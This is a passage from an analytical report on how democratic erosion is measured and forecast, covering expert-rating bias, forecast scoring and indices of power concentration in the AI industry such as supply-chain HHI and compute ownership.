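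Another limit is that only about 20% of the eligible experts took part. They were no more likely than the other experts to rate a declining country, and their ratings had not changed differently, but experts without a doctorate were less likely to respond. Several of the researchers, including Gerring, Pemstein and Carl Henrik Knutsen, also help to run V-Dem, so they had an interest in the result. However, they registered the main analyses beforehand, consulted both Little and Meng on the design, and had Little help choose the items most open to bias.

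V-Dem could test for rising standards more directly by having experts rate the same set of its vignettes, which describe invented cases, every few years. Because the facts would be identical, falling scores would show that standards had risen. This would not detect the other form of bias, in which standards stay the same but experts hear about more abuses.

### Events as a third kind of evidence

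Baron, Blair and colleagues (2024), in *A Guide to Measuring Democratic Erosion*, recommend recording events before scoring them. Their Democratic Erosion Event Dataset listed 5,979 events from 2000 to 2023 in 143 countries. It sorts them into precursors of erosion such as polarisation, symptoms such as curbs on courts, acts of resistance such as protests, and events that destabilise autocracies. The Democratic Erosion Consortium's *DEED ACE Codebook v7* (2025) adds categories from research on how autocracies consolidate power.

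The dataset helps to explain individual disagreements. In Turkey, V-Dem's score and the countable average moved together until about 2012, after which V-Dem's score fell steeply while the countable average stayed roughly level. The recorded events jump in 2013, when the government violently suppressed mass protests, and again in 2016, when it answered a failed coup with a state of emergency and widespread arrests. These events don't change a count of legal parties or term limits, so Baron and colleagues conclude that the countable indicators understate Turkey's decline. In Brazil, 2020 was the worst year since 2000 according to V-Dem and the best according to the countable average.

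Event counts don't settle the global question, however. Little and Meng used an earlier version of the same dataset as evidence that reporting on backsliding had grown, while Baron and colleagues use it as evidence of what governments did. A rising count fits both readings. The dataset also gives a coup the same weight as a crackdown on one protest, and its compilers must judge which events to include. Baron and colleagues treat Turkey's failed coup as erosion, but note elsewhere that researchers disagree about whether failed threats to democracy count.

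The selection of countries is a bigger problem. According to the Democratic Erosion Consortium's *Case selection*, students write the case studies, and they choose from countries whose V-Dem Liberal Democracy score has dropped far enough since 2000. The dataset can therefore help explain why a score fell, but it can't show how often similar events happened in countries whose scores held steady. An independent check would need to cover countries chosen at random, regardless of their scores.

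### Keeping counts and judgements in separate columns

The dispute was possible only because researchers could separate factual indicators from expert ratings. In V-Dem's Electoral Democracy Index, two of the five parts (suffrage and elected officials) are largely factual, and the other three rest on expert ratings. When the two kinds move in opposite directions, the total can stay flat and hide the disagreement.

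Anyone who tracks a contested trend should report indicators based on counts separately from those based on expert judgment, and say in advance how they will interpret a disagreement between the two. If experts report that AI companies' influence over governments is growing while counts of contracts, meetings and regulatory exemptions stay flat, the experts may have been swayed by a popular story, or the influence may run through channels that nobody counts. Researchers can check the first possibility by testing the experts' standards with fixed vignettes, and the second by asking the experts to name the channels and then starting to count those.

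The philosopher of science Crasnow (2025), in *Objectivity of Measurement in Political Science*, warns against treating countable indicators as the foundation for judging raters' scores. Crasnow compares democracy with temperature. To build a good thermometer, scientists needed to know how temperature relates to pressure and volume, but they could not establish this without thermometers, so they improved their instruments and theories together. On this view, a measure of democracy is objective if it fits with theory, observation and successful use. Crasnow takes no side on whether democracy has declined.

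Relying only on agreement among ratings, theories and headlines is risky here, because a shared mood would also produce it. Countable indicators are useful because they can fail to match the rest. They did here, so V-Dem's researchers tested their experts for pessimism, and Freedom House had to specify which freedoms it believed were declining.

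## Forecasts of democratic breakdown and how they scored

The dispute over pessimistic raters was hard to settle because nobody can look up a country's true level of democracy. A forecast is easier to check, because a clearly defined event has either happened by the deadline or it hasn't. Statistical models, panels of political scientists and prediction platforms have all produced such forecasts of democratic breakdown.

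### Steps down a four-step scale

V-Dem sorts countries into closed autocracies, electoral autocracies, electoral democracies and liberal democracies. *Varieties of Forecasts* (Morgan, Beger and Glynn, 2019) introduced a model that estimates the chance of an adverse regime transition, meaning a move down this scale, within two years. Any drop from one year to the next counts, whether a democracy becomes an autocracy or an electoral autocracy abandons multiparty elections. The base rate is about 4%, or roughly seven of the 169 countries.

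The online version, V-Dem's *V-Forecast*, draws on more than 400 variables. They include V-Dem's own ratings and outside data on income, population, ethnic groups' access to power, coups and armed conflict. All of them come from the year before the forecast window, so data for 2016 produce the forecast for 2017–2018. Three methods then estimate each country's risk:

- a logistic regression that shrinks the weights of weak variables towards zero;
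- a random forest, the method Weitzel and colleagues used to predict expert scores from countable facts;
- a gradient-boosted forest, which builds decision trees one after another so that each corrects the errors of those before it.

V-Dem takes the plain average of the three estimates, which improved accuracy in its tests.

V-Dem tested the model on past years by training it on data from 1970 to 2009 and using the 2010 data to forecast 2011–2012. It then added 2010 to the training data, forecast the next window, and repeated this for each later year whose outcome was known. This test is stricter than the Political Instability Task Force's, because the task force had chosen its four variables with data from the decade it was forecasting. V-Dem's test still contains some hindsight, because V-Dem revises its ratings every year, and the 2010 ratings it used differ slightly from those a forecaster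 would have had at the time.

### What 0.45 adds to 0.85

In test forecasts for 2010–2019, the averaged model had an AUC of 0.85. Its average precision (the area under the precision-recall curve) was 0.45, compared with 0.04 for chance.

The second figure is more informative when events are rare. Suppose seven of 169 countries fall a step, and two hypothetical models rank all 169 by risk.

| | Ranks of the seven countries that fell | AUC | Average precision |
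|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 25th to 31st | 0.85 | 0.14 |
| Model B | 1st to 4th, and 61st to 63rd | 0.85 | 0.61 |

An analyst with time to study ten countries would find none of the seven cases with model A and four with model B. The two models have the same AUC because it gives equal weight to mistakes anywhere in the ranking, and most of the ranking consists of safe countries that nobody would study anyway. V-Dem's 0.45 suggests that its model ranks many of the real cases near the top.

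The score is also more than five times the 0.084 of Baillie and colleagues' two-year model of political instability, but the two models forecast different things. V-Dem's ratings supply both the outcome and many of the predictors, as they do for its watchlist, so part of the high score probably comes from spotting countries just above the line between two categories.

The share of countries with an event also varies by year, from about 1.4% in the quietest to 10% in the worst. Both of V-Dem's published scores depend only on how the model ranks countries, so neither would show whether its probabilities were too high in quiet years or too low in bad ones.

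The last forecast window on the dashboard is 2022–2023. The overview page of V-Dem's *V-Forecast* lists no later round and no score for that window, although one could be calculated from V-Dem's own regime categories for those years. The published scores therefore cover only the simulated forecasts. This matters because the task force's model also looked best in its test decade and did worse afterwards.

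The overview page also describes a second tool, DemSpace, which made forecasts for 2020–2021. For each of six areas of democratic life, such as elections and the flow of information, it estimates the chance of improvement ("opening") and the chance of decline ("closing"). Users can compare the two, which the regime model doesn't allow.

### Experts who expected too much trouble

Bright Line Watch, a project run by political scientists, has surveyed American academics about their country's democracy since 2017. It also asks them how likely particular events are. Little worked with the project to score four waves of these forecasts in *The Accuracy of Expert Forecasts of Negative Democratic Events*. The scored forecasts covered 69 possible events that were clearly bad for democracy and had a known outcome, such as election disputes leading to violence that killed more than ten people. On average,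 254 experts forecast each event.

The experts gave these events an average probability of about 45%, and 22% of them happened. The gap was especially wide in October 2024, when the average forecast was 44% and 11% of the events happened. Individual forecasts were less reliable when the expert was more confident. Events that an expert gave a 40–50% chance happened less than a quarter of the time, and those given more than 90% happened 61% of the time.

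Among the experts, specialists in American politics were the least pessimistic, though they still overstated the risk by almost 20 percentage points. Experts who rated American democracy lowest made forecasts only slightly better than answering 50% every time. Those who had completed ten or more surveys were more accurate than newcomers. Little notes that these results can't show whether experts have become more pessimistic over time, because the questions changed between waves.

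The experts were much better as a group. Of the 40 events with a median forecast below 50%, only one happened, the indictment of President Biden's son Hunter by the end of 2023. Of the 16 with a median above 75%, 13 happened. If 22% of all 69 events happened, only about one of the 13 in between did. These counts imply an AUC between 0.87 and 0.98, so the medians separated events that happened from those that didn't very well, even though the probabilities were too high.

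### Correcting for pessimism

If experts predictably overstate risk, an analyst can correct for it. Little fitted a curve that converts the experts' median probability for an event into how often events with similar forecasts had happened. The curve leaves a forecast of 98% almost unchanged but lowers 70% to 41% and 50% to 14%. Little also fitted a similar curve to the individual forecasts.

The table compares the Brier scores with two simple baselines. The second, always answering 22%, scores 0.17 (0.22 × 0.78).

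| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| 50% for every event | 0.25 |
| Individual experts | 0.20 |
| 22% for every event | 0.17 |
| Median of the experts | 0.17 |
| Individual experts, corrected | 0.14 |
| Median of the experts, corrected | 0.10 |

Before correction, the median forecast did no better than giving every event the same 22% chance. Nobody knew that rate beforehand, so the comparison puts the experts at a disadvantage, but the correction uses the same hindsight. Little reports that the corrected median cuts the error by 57% compared with random guessing. Compared with always answering 22%, it cuts the error by about 42%, which is still a large improvement.

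However, Little fitted the curves to the same 69 events used to score the corrected forecasts, and describes no test on events held back from the fitting, so the score of 0.10 probably overstates how well the correction will work in future. The middle of the curve is the least certain part, because it depends on about 13 events. If two or three more of them had happened, a forecast of 50% would have needed a much smaller correction.

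The events are also linked, since many concern the same president or election. A better test would fit the curve to three waves and score it on the fourth. Events happened half as often in the October 2024 wave as in the whole set, so a curve fitted to the other three waves would probably have corrected that wave's forecasts too little.

### How the forecasts for Trump's second term turned out

The survey of November 2024 offered a chance to test the correction on new events. Bright Line Watch's *America Looks Ahead to a Second Trump Term* (2024) published the experts' forecasts, which included these medians:

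| Event | Median forecast |
|---|---|
| The Justice Department suspends a prosecution over the 2020 election or 6 January | 98% |
| Trump pardons himself | 79% |
| Trump directs the Justice Department to investigate Biden or another leading Democrat | 75% |
| A new board reviews generals and recommends removals | 70% |
| The administration deports millions of undocumented immigrants | 67% |
| The Senate parliamentarian is removed by 30 June 2025 | 50% |
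| Trump tries to stay in power after January 2029 | 45% |

Two other forecasts gave a 90% chance that the Justice Department would drop each of its two criminal cases against Trump before the inauguration. Both came true before the report was published, so they tested little. The first of the events in the table happened on Trump's first day back in office, when he ordered the dismissal of the pending 6 January cases. The parliamentarian kept the job past the deadline, so correcting that forecast from 50% to 14% cut its contribution to the Brier score from 0.25 to 0.02, though this is only one case.

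Most of the other questions had no deadline before the end of Trump's term, so the 79% forecast of a self-pardon cannot count as wrong until January 2029. Several were also ambiguous. For example, it was unclear how many deportations count as "millions". The project's July 2026 report still bases its correction on past surveys and gives no score for the November 2024 list.

In April 2025 Bright Line Watch compared its experts' forecasts with those on two prediction platforms, Metaculus and Polymarket. *Threats to democracy and academic freedom after Trump’s second first 100 days* (2025) reports that the experts gave every event a higher probability. They put the chance of the government sending American citizens to prison in El Salvador at 50%, against 14% on the platforms. The correction for pessimism closed much of the gap, but it went too far on one question, about a government scheme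 to reward tips that lead to deportations, where the experts' 60% was already close to the platforms' 55%. The experts were more optimistic than Metaculus forecasters about how many journalists would face criminal charges before 2027, with a median of 29 against 53. A correction for pessimism on yes-or-no questions may therefore not carry over to questions about quantities.

By September 2025 the project was combining forecasts from corrected experts, Metaculus and an AI forecaster called Mantic. Bright Line Watch's *Violence, redistricting, and democratic norms in Trump’s America* (2025) listed five serious threats that this combination rated as more likely than not. Similar questions later became part of a forecasting tournament, and Bright Line Watch's *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026) gives their status in August 2026:

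| Rated more likely than not in September 2025 | Similar tournament question for 2025–2026 |
|---|---|
| Officials override normal procedures to protect the president's allies in legal cases | Happened |
| Officials override them to pursue the president's opponents | Happened |
| The government orders the revocation of a citizenship because of later conduct | Happened, though the question asks only whether the government sought this |
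| Troops deploy to a third metropolitan area | Organisers annulled the question after a mistaken "yes" |
| An official orders law enforcement not to enforce a court order | Had not happened; forecast at 19% |

Three of the five forecasts came true within a year. Suspension of habeas corpus, the right to challenge detention in court, was among the events rated much less likely, and it had not happened by August 2026.

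### Thirty-nine questions with written rules

The tournament runs on Metaculus and offers $10,000 in prizes. It has 39 questions about the United States, each asked for 2025–2026 and again for 2027–2028, with written rules for resolving them. *U.S. Democracy Threat Index* (2025) averages the 39 probabilities into a single score. This weights every question equally, as the Fragile States Index does with its indicators.

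By August 2026, 11 of the 37 questions that remained valid for the first period had resolved "yes". Four of those events had happened before the tournament started. Of the other seven, five were the ones forecasters had rated most likely and two were surprises. Metaculus had given 7% to a senior military leader joining an election campaign, and 13% to a company receiving a government contract worth over $100 million after it, or someone linked to it, spent $1 million on a group tied to the president.

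In both cases, the human forecasters had missed evidence that was already public. Two AI forecasters, Preseen and FutureSearch, had found it and gave probabilities of 92% or more. In four other cases, one or both raised a false alarm, giving a high probability because they counted past events as already satisfying the rules. Bright Line Watch judged the evidence insufficient in those cases. Preseen, for example, gave a 98% chance that a state had lost its law against lawsuits meant to silence critics, while Metaculus gave 3%. The AI forecasters were useful here for searching the public record, provided that a person checked what they found.

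A tournament's average forecast can also fall when the risk has not changed, because the events have less time left to happen. If an event has a 40% chance of happening over two years and the risk is constant, then after one year without it, the chance that it happens in the second is 23% (1 − √0.6). Bright Line Watch adjusted for this effect and found that most forecasts had been stable since January 2026, even though the raw probabilities had dropped.

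Forecasters were also too pessimistic about the project's own ratings. Metaculus predicted that experts would rate American democracy at 50 out of 100 at the end of 2025, and Mantic predicted 52. Bright Line Watch's *The Persistence of Diminished Democracy in a Second Trump Presidency* (2026) reports a rating of 60 in late December and the first days of January, which fell to 56 after American forces captured Venezuela's president on 3 January. The forecasts were therefore 8 to 10 points too low before the capture and 4 to 6 points too low after it. In July 2026 the rating was 60 again, and Metaculus forecast a fall to 51 by the end of the year.

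The July survey also separated attempts from results. The chance that a leader weakens democracy is the chance of an attempt multiplied by the chance that it works. If the Justice Department announced an investigation or prosecution of a leading opposition politician in 2027–2028, the experts gave a 79% chance of charges in the first such case and a 7% chance of a conviction by the end of 2030. An indicator that counts only announcements would not distinguish failed cases from successful ones.

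### Coups and other irregular exits

A democracy can also break down suddenly. Beger, Dorff and Ward (2014), in *Irregular Leadership Changes in 2014*, forecast cases in which a leader gains or loses power outside a country's laws and conventions. Their monthly data cover up to 168 countries from March 2001 to March 2014 and contain 45 such changes. About 35% were military coups, 38% followed mass protests, and most of the rest were armed revolts or coups by civilians. The Political Instability Task Force sponsored the work, and Andreas Beger later helped build V-Dem's model.

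The model separately estimates whether a country is at risk at all and, if it is, how soon a change is likely. Slow-moving conditions such as wealth and regime type mostly affect the first estimate, while protests or conflict inside the government mostly affect the second. Beger and colleagues built seven of these models, each on a single theme such as protest, finance or the leader's characteristics. They then combined the forecasts, weighting each model by its past accuracy and how much it added to the others.

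The forecast for April to September 2014 was delivered on 8 May. It listed Ukraine, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Yemen, Egypt and Thailand among the countries at highest risk. Two weeks later the Thai army seized power. Ukraine's president had already fled in February, before the window opened. Yemen's president resigned under pressure from rebels in January 2015, after the window had closed, so the forecast was wrong about the date there but arguably right about the country. There were 45 such changes of leadership in 157 months, which gave an average country about a 1% chance of one in any half-year. One hit among five named countries is therefore a good result, though it is only one event.

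*Can We Predict Which Countries Are Most at Risk of a Coup?*, an LSE study by master's students, covers 150 countries from 1980 to 2024. One of its two models compares each country with the past cases it most resembles. For Burkina Faso in 2022, nine of the ten closest matches were followed by coups, and Burkina Faso had two that year. The models missed the assault on the US Capitol in January 2021 and the storming of Brazil's government buildings in January 2023. The students describe these misses as a limit on the framework's scope, because it relies on structural conditions and cannot detect crises driven by rhetoric. That may be true, but a forecaster has to set such a limit before the events, because otherwise any miss can be declared out of scope.

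The students also report one apparent success, in Haiti. Its estimated coup risk in 2024 was only about 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, but this was 1.57 standard deviations above the country's own average, and a coup followed within weeks. If countries' risk scores followed a bell curve, about 6% of countries, or roughly nine of the 150, would be that far above their own average at any time. The students don't report how many similar spikes passed without a crisis, and neither does Haken in his account of Tunisia.

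Djuve's *Forecasting Regime Breakdown* describes a larger effort that uses data on more than 2,000 regime changes over 230 years. It makes monthly forecasts and treats self-coups, in which leaders illegally seize extra power, as a separate type of breakdown. This distinction matters for studying concentrated power because a self-coup strengthens the person already in charge, while an ordinary coup removes them. The conference abstract doesn't include scores for the forecasts.

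### A ranking, a probability or an explanation

These methods produce different things, and people who monitor democracy need different things at different times.

| Method | Main output | Published evidence |
|---|---|---|
| V-Dem's regime model | Ranking of countries | AUC 0.85 and average precision 0.45 in simulated forecasts |
| Corrected expert medians | Probability of a named event | Brier score 0.10, on the events used to fit the correction |
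| Metaculus tournament | Probability of a named event | 11 of 37 events so far; final results after 2026 |
| Beger and colleagues | Ranking of countries | One coup in the five countries named |
| LSE | Comparison with past cases | Selected hits and misses |

A ranking by risk is enough for deciding which countries to monitor. An organisation that can send observers to ten countries needs to know which ten are at highest risk, and it would choose the same ten whether the tenth's risk was 8% or 20%.

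Deciding whether to act on a warning requires a probability. Suppose a precaution costs half as much as the damage it would prevent, so it is worth taking only if the event is more than 50% likely. The experts' 70% forecast of a board to remove generals would justify the precaution, but the corrected forecast of 41% would not. The correction hardly changes the order of the events, so someone who only wanted a ranking could ignore it.

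Deciding how to respond to a risk requires knowing what causes it, and the models in the table offer little help with that. V-Dem warns that its methods are too complex to show which variables drive a forecast. The LSE study reports its most important variables, led by military influence in government, but it also finds that stronger judicial constraints on the executive are associated with a higher risk of coups. The students suggest that rulers in some countries use the courts as a weapon. Judicial constraints could also be a proxy for something else about those countries. Reading the association as causal would imply that weakening the courts helps prevent coups.

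The seven themed models that Beger and colleagues combined come closer to testing explanations, because each represents one account of why leaders fall. If the protest model forecasts well year after year and the finance model doesn't, that is evidence about which account deserves attention. The models' weights in the combined forecast can't show this alone, since a model also loses weight when another makes nearly the same forecasts, so an analyst would have to publish each model's score separately.

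## Existing attempts to measure power in AI

Researchers trying to measure power in AI still disagree about what to count. They also have no historical record like the decades of coups, uprisings and rigged elections against which forecasters of democratic breakdown could test their models. Some have designed an index based on a theory of power, while others have borrowed economists' measures of market concentration.

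### The AI Power Disparity Index

In 2025 five researchers, three of them at Carnegie Mellon University, proposed an AI Power Disparity Index. Their proposal contains no scores. It defines the concept, which is the first of the ten steps for building an index in the OECD's *Handbook*, and only recommends a method for the rest.

The design follows the political scientist Robert Dahl, who held that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. Power in this sense belongs to a pair of actors, so the team describes each pair with six entries rather than giving a company one number for its total power, which it considers futile. The example below is invented.

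| Entry | Meaning | A cloud company's power over a university |
|---|---|---|
| Bases | Resources that A can draw on | The company owns large data centres |
| Means | How A uses them to affect B | It offers researchers free computing time |
| Scope | The parts of B's behaviour that A can affect | Which topics the researchers study |
| Degree | How far A changes the probability of each action | Projects on very large models rise from 20% to 50% of the total |
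| Cost to A | What the influence costs A | The price of the computing time |
| Cost to B | What the influence costs B | Dependence on one supplier |

The degree is the closest entry to Dahl's definition and the hardest to measure. Researchers can count the projects after the offer, but the 20% is what would have happened without it, which nobody observes. They would have to estimate it, for instance from similar universities that received no offer. Bases are much easier to count, so researchers may be tempted to fill the index with data centres and budgets. The team lists reducing power to resources as a common mistake.

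The proposal also needs to define the cost to B more clearly. It describes this in one place as the cost of complying with A and in another as the cost of refusing. A high cost of refusing gives A more power over B, whereas a high cost of complying gives B more reason to resist.

The index would start with four groups: academia, civil society, the technology sector and government. Each can have power over the other three, which makes 12 one-way relationships and, with six entries for each, 72 entries. Groups this broad can obscure changes within them. If one company bought all its rivals, the technology sector's power over universities and governments might look unchanged, even though control of AI had become far more concentrated. The team acknowledges that the groups are not uniform and suggests that a final version could split the technology sector into, for example, ten actors. That would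 make 13 actors, 156 relationships and 936 entries.

The team recommends choosing the indicators with the Delphi method, in which experts answer questions anonymously over several rounds. After each round, organisers summarise the answers and the experts revise their own, until the answers stop changing. The questions would cover which actors to include, what to measure, where to find data and how to handle gaps. Anonymity matters more than usual here because the experts would themselves have unequal power, and a campaigner may hesitate to contradict a well-known company scientist in a meeting.

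### Does the design lean towards finding disparity?

The word "disparity" in the name suggests a result before anyone has collected data. So does the purpose of showing policymakers where imbalances are most severe and helping to hold powerful actors to account.

In its preliminary analysis, the team similarly concludes that the largest disparities lie between the technology sector and everyone else, and that the sector is gaining power. It cites cheaper hardware, growing private investment and the wide availability of highly capable models as evidence. Growing investment does suggest that companies are gaining power. But cheaper hardware and widely available models could just as easily help universities, governments and small firms, as people who expect AI to spread power have predicted.

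The choice of experts could add to the problem. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a separate Delphi study, used a panel of 272 experts. Of these, 99% had worked on AI risk for at least two years, and 29% listed power centralisation and the unfair distribution of benefits among their areas of expertise. Among those who named a type of employer, 69% worked at universities or other research organisations and 4% at leading AI companies. This panel suited a study of risks, but a panel recruited in the same way to design a power index would probably include few people who think AI spreads power.

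The proposal has several safeguards against this. The team would recruit from all four groups, including technology companies. Organisers usually begin with people they know, so the team recommends a second round of recruitment through open calls and professional bodies to fill the gaps. Experts could challenge the whole approach in an opening discussion, before seeing any proposed indicators. The team also says it does not consider equal power ideal, since governments, for example, should have more power over regulation than companies.

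The index is structured more fairly than its name suggests. It records a government's power over a company as well as the company's power over the government, so it could show companies losing power. But it leaves out two kinds of power that Dahl's critics consider important, keeping an issue off the agenda and shaping what people want. AI companies may have a good deal of both, so the index could understate their power. The choice of indicators is a greater danger. Stable answers from a Delphi panel are evidence of reliability but not of validity, and a panel could agree on a list in which every item rises as the industry grows.

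### Scoring AI developers on whom they consult

In *Measuring What Matters*, Mushkani uses the AI Pluralism Index to score AI developers on how much the people affected by their systems can influence objectives, data practices, safeguards and deployment. Coders look for public evidence under four equally weighted headings: participatory governance, inclusivity and diversity, transparency, and accountability. For example, they give credit for an advisory board that publishes its remit and minutes, but not for a feedback form with no record of what the company did with the replies.

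Companies publish little of this, so most of the answers are unknown. Mushkani therefore calculates three scores, which treat unknown answers as failures, leave them out, or treat them as passes. Two invented companies with ten indicators each show how much this matters:

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Indicators with evidence | 2 | 8 |
| Indicators passed | 2 | 5 |
| Score if unknowns count as failures | 0.20 | 0.50 |
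| Score if unknowns are left out | 1.00 | 0.63 |
| Score if unknowns count as passes | 1.00 | 0.70 |

Company A published almost nothing but comes out ahead on two of the three scores.

The pilot scored OpenAI 0.32 and Anthropic 0.20, leaving out indicators whose status was unknown. It had evidence for about 40% of the indicators for OpenAI and 28% for Anthropic. If that evidence were spread evenly over the four headings, OpenAI's score could be anywhere from 0.13 to 0.73 and Anthropic's from 0.06 to 0.78, so the pilot does not establish which company is more pluralistic. Mushkani describes the results as a baseline rather than a ranking, and recommends that organisations buying AI systems use the lowest of the three scores.

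The index measures how companies behave, not how much power they have. A dominant company with a good documentation team could improve its score every year while its market share grew. In the pilot, Meta and the non-profit research group EleutherAI both scored about 0.14, although Meta has far more resources. Mushkani acknowledges that companies could publish documents without changing what they do, and that community-led projects are underrepresented. The index would still be useful alongside market data, because market share would not show that a company had given up some power by sharing decisions with outsiders.

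### How economists measure concentration

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) is the sum of the squared market shares of all the firms in a market. Suppose four firms have 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. The market's HHI is then 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. A monopoly scores 10,000. Some researchers write shares as fractions, which puts the same market at 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Squaring the shares gives large firms more influence on the result. The firm with 40% contributes more than half of the total, and the firm with 10% contributes a thirtieth. Dividing 10,000 by the HHI gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score, here 3.3. Since 2023 American competition authorities have treated a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Their 2010 guidelines had set the line at 2,500, so a market that stayed at 2,000 moved into the highly concentrated category when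 the threshold changed.

The Gini coefficient, another common measure, describes inequality among the firms in a market. It is 0 when all firms are the same size and approaches 1 when one firm has nearly everything. The two measures can move in opposite directions. Suppose four firms have 25% each, and then six small rivals enter and take 2% each, leaving the original four with 22% each. The Gini coefficient rises from 0 to 0.48, even though the four largest firms' combined share falls from 100% to 88%.

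| | Before entry | After entry |
|---|---|---|
| HHI | 2,500 | 1,960 |
| Equal-sized firms | 4.0 | 5.1 |
| Gini coefficient | 0 | 0.48 |

The large firms lost customers, and the HHI fell. The Gini coefficient rose because the market now included small firms, which made firm sizes more unequal. Anyone who says that concentration is rising therefore has to specify the measure.

### Counting ties between companies

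*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* builds its network from public documents, starting with 36 organisations that supply large AI models. For each organisation and each month since November 2022, software searched Google for the name together with words such as "partnership" or "acquisition". A language model then read the pages and recorded who had invested in, supplied or worked with whom. Without duplicates and rarely mentioned names, the network has 4,520 actors and 37,472 ties. In a random sample of 50 records, 45 were confirmed in full, one contained an error, and four could not be checked.

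They calculated concentration from ties between companies only:

| Part of the network | Companies | Gini | HHI (0 to 1) | Equal-sized companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ties | 3,677 | 0.835 | 0.020 | 51 |
| Investment | 2,020 | 0.780 | 0.012 | 83 |
| Data | 559 | 0.764 | 0.026 | 38 |
| Models | 1,204 | 0.873 | 0.036 | 28 |
| Compute and hardware | 740 | 0.881 | 0.054 | 18 |

The best-connected tenth of companies had 80% of all the ties. Even the HHI for compute and hardware, 0.054, is only 540 on the 10,000-point scale, less than a third of the American threshold. The network is therefore very unequal by the Gini coefficient but not concentrated by the HHI standards of a competition authority.

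The trend depends on the measure too. The paper concludes that concentration has been rising, and reports that the Gini coefficient, the share of the top tenth and the number of equal-sized companies all trended upwards between December 2022 and June 2026, although the first two fell during 2023. But a rising number of equal-sized companies means a falling HHI, which indicates lower concentration. As in the invented market, many small companies probably joined at the edge of the network while the leaders' shares shrank. This evidence supports the claim that the gap between large and small companies has widened, but not the claim that fewer companies now account for most of the activity.

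The way the researchers gathered the data also affects these figures. They found every document by searching for one of 36 names, so those organisations have more ties by design, and the network looks more unequal than it is. But the searches returned at most about 60 results a month for each name, however many deals the organisation had made, which makes the largest organisations look more alike. The researchers acknowledge the bias towards large model providers, and nobody knows the net effect on the HHI.

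A tie is also a poor unit of power. The dataset counts a relationship once for every month in which documents report it, so Microsoft's investment in OpenAI counts 48 times, once for each month covered. The concentration figures include only established ties, so they leave out ByteDance's reported plan to spend about $14 billion on NVIDIA chips in 2026. TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer, isn't among the 15 companies with the most ties, and it comes first only when the researchers rank companies by how close they are to the start of the supply chain.

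### Following the supply chain upstream

*Artificial Intelligence*, the 2026 paper on chokepoints, uses shares of output, sales or usage, rather than ties, to calculate the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) at each stage of production. It finds that concentration rises steeply from the finished product back towards the raw materials.

| Stage | Leading share | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| Use of the most advanced models | 19% (largest company) | About 1,150 |
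| Cloud computing | 63% (three companies) | 1,410 |
| High-bandwidth memory for AI chips | About 57% (largest company) | 4,174 |
| Advanced chip packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 |
| Gallium production | 99% (China) | 9,804 |
| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines | 100% (ASML) | 10,000 |

Public debate and competition authorities have focused on AI models, the stage with the lowest score. Authorities can do little about the upper end of the supply chain in any case. For example, an American merger review cannot create a second maker of lithography machines or change how much gallium China refines.

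The paper labels each figure by how directly it was measured. Gallium production comes from official statistics. Model usage comes from OpenRouter, which passes developers' requests to many companies' models, so it leaves out everyone who buys directly from a provider. The steepness of the rise also depends partly on the choice of unit, because the gallium figure treats China as one producer while the model figure treats each company separately. Even so, the figures for the table's three chip stages (memory, packaging and lithography) also treat companies separately, and those stages are roughly four to nine times as concentrated as model usage.

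Much of this concentration is reversible in principle. China processes 93% of the world's graphite but has only 32% of the reserves, and it refines 79% of the cobalt with just over 1% of the reserves. For every mineral with reported reserves, the HHI is lowest for reserves, higher for mining and highest for refining. Countries could therefore build refineries elsewhere, although that takes years and private firms hesitate to compete with a dominant producer that can undercut them. The number of new refineries under construction could be an early sign of power spreading in this part of the chain.

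### Who owns the compute and who uses it

Computing capacity for AI, usually called compute, is the resource that both sides of the debate mention most. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of it at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. This is some of the clearest evidence that concentration is rising, although the data do not cover every chip.

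Stead and Hobbs estimate that Amazon, Microsoft and Google alone hold more than two-thirds. The two estimates probably use different dates or definitions, because both could be right for the same date only if Meta and Oracle together owned less than 5%. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* estimates that Google holds about a quarter of the compute sold since 2022. If the other four companies shared the remaining 46% equally, the HHI would be at least 1,150, equivalent to no more than nine equal owners.

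About three-quarters of Google's compute comes from chips it designed, while the other four companies rely mainly on NVIDIA. Google's own chips would then make up roughly 19% of the world's AI compute, leaving NVIDIA with at most 81%. *Artificial Intelligence* puts one firm's share of AI accelerators, the chips that do most of the calculations, at 86%. An estimate based on chip sales may miss chips that a company makes for its own use.

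Ownership figures also don't show who uses the chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that most developers of frontier models, the most advanced of their time, do not own the chips they use. When OpenAI rents computing time from Microsoft, the ownership figures list those chips under Microsoft. Google's chips serve its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, but also its other products and its cloud customers, according to Epoch AI. A company can therefore look powerful in the ownership figures because it rents capacity to its competitors.

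Owners and users of AI compute have different kinds of power. An owner can raise prices or decline to renew a contract, while a user decides which models to train and who may use them. Epoch AI estimates that most AI compute probably does not go to the leading laboratories, but that OpenAI and Anthropic are increasing their compute faster than the world as a whole. Concentration could therefore rise among users while it falls among owners. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) describes a new dataset on how much compute five leading developers use, so researchers can begin to track concentration among users and owners separately.

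### Eighteen equal companies or one

Every figure in the next table describes either the hardware behind AI or the market for AI models. All are on the 10,000-point scale.

| What the researchers count | HHI | Equal-sized actors |
|---|---|---|
| **Hardware** | | |
| Ties between companies | 540 | 18 |
| Compute owned | 1,150 or more | 9 or fewer |
| High-bandwidth memory sold | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| AI accelerators supplied | 7,400 or more | 1.4 or fewer |
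| Advanced packaging | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| **Models** | | |
| Ties between companies | 360 | 28 |
| Frontier models released, by developer | 490 | 20 |
| Usage on OpenRouter, by company | 1,150 | 9 |
| Frontier models released, by country | 5,539 | 1.8 |

A commentator could cite a careful study to describe AI hardware as either an industry of 18 equal companies or a near-monopoly. The figures are compatible because they measure different things. The number of ties shows which companies do business with many partners. The share of accelerators is closer to what most people mean by power, because it shows whom a chip buyer has to deal with.

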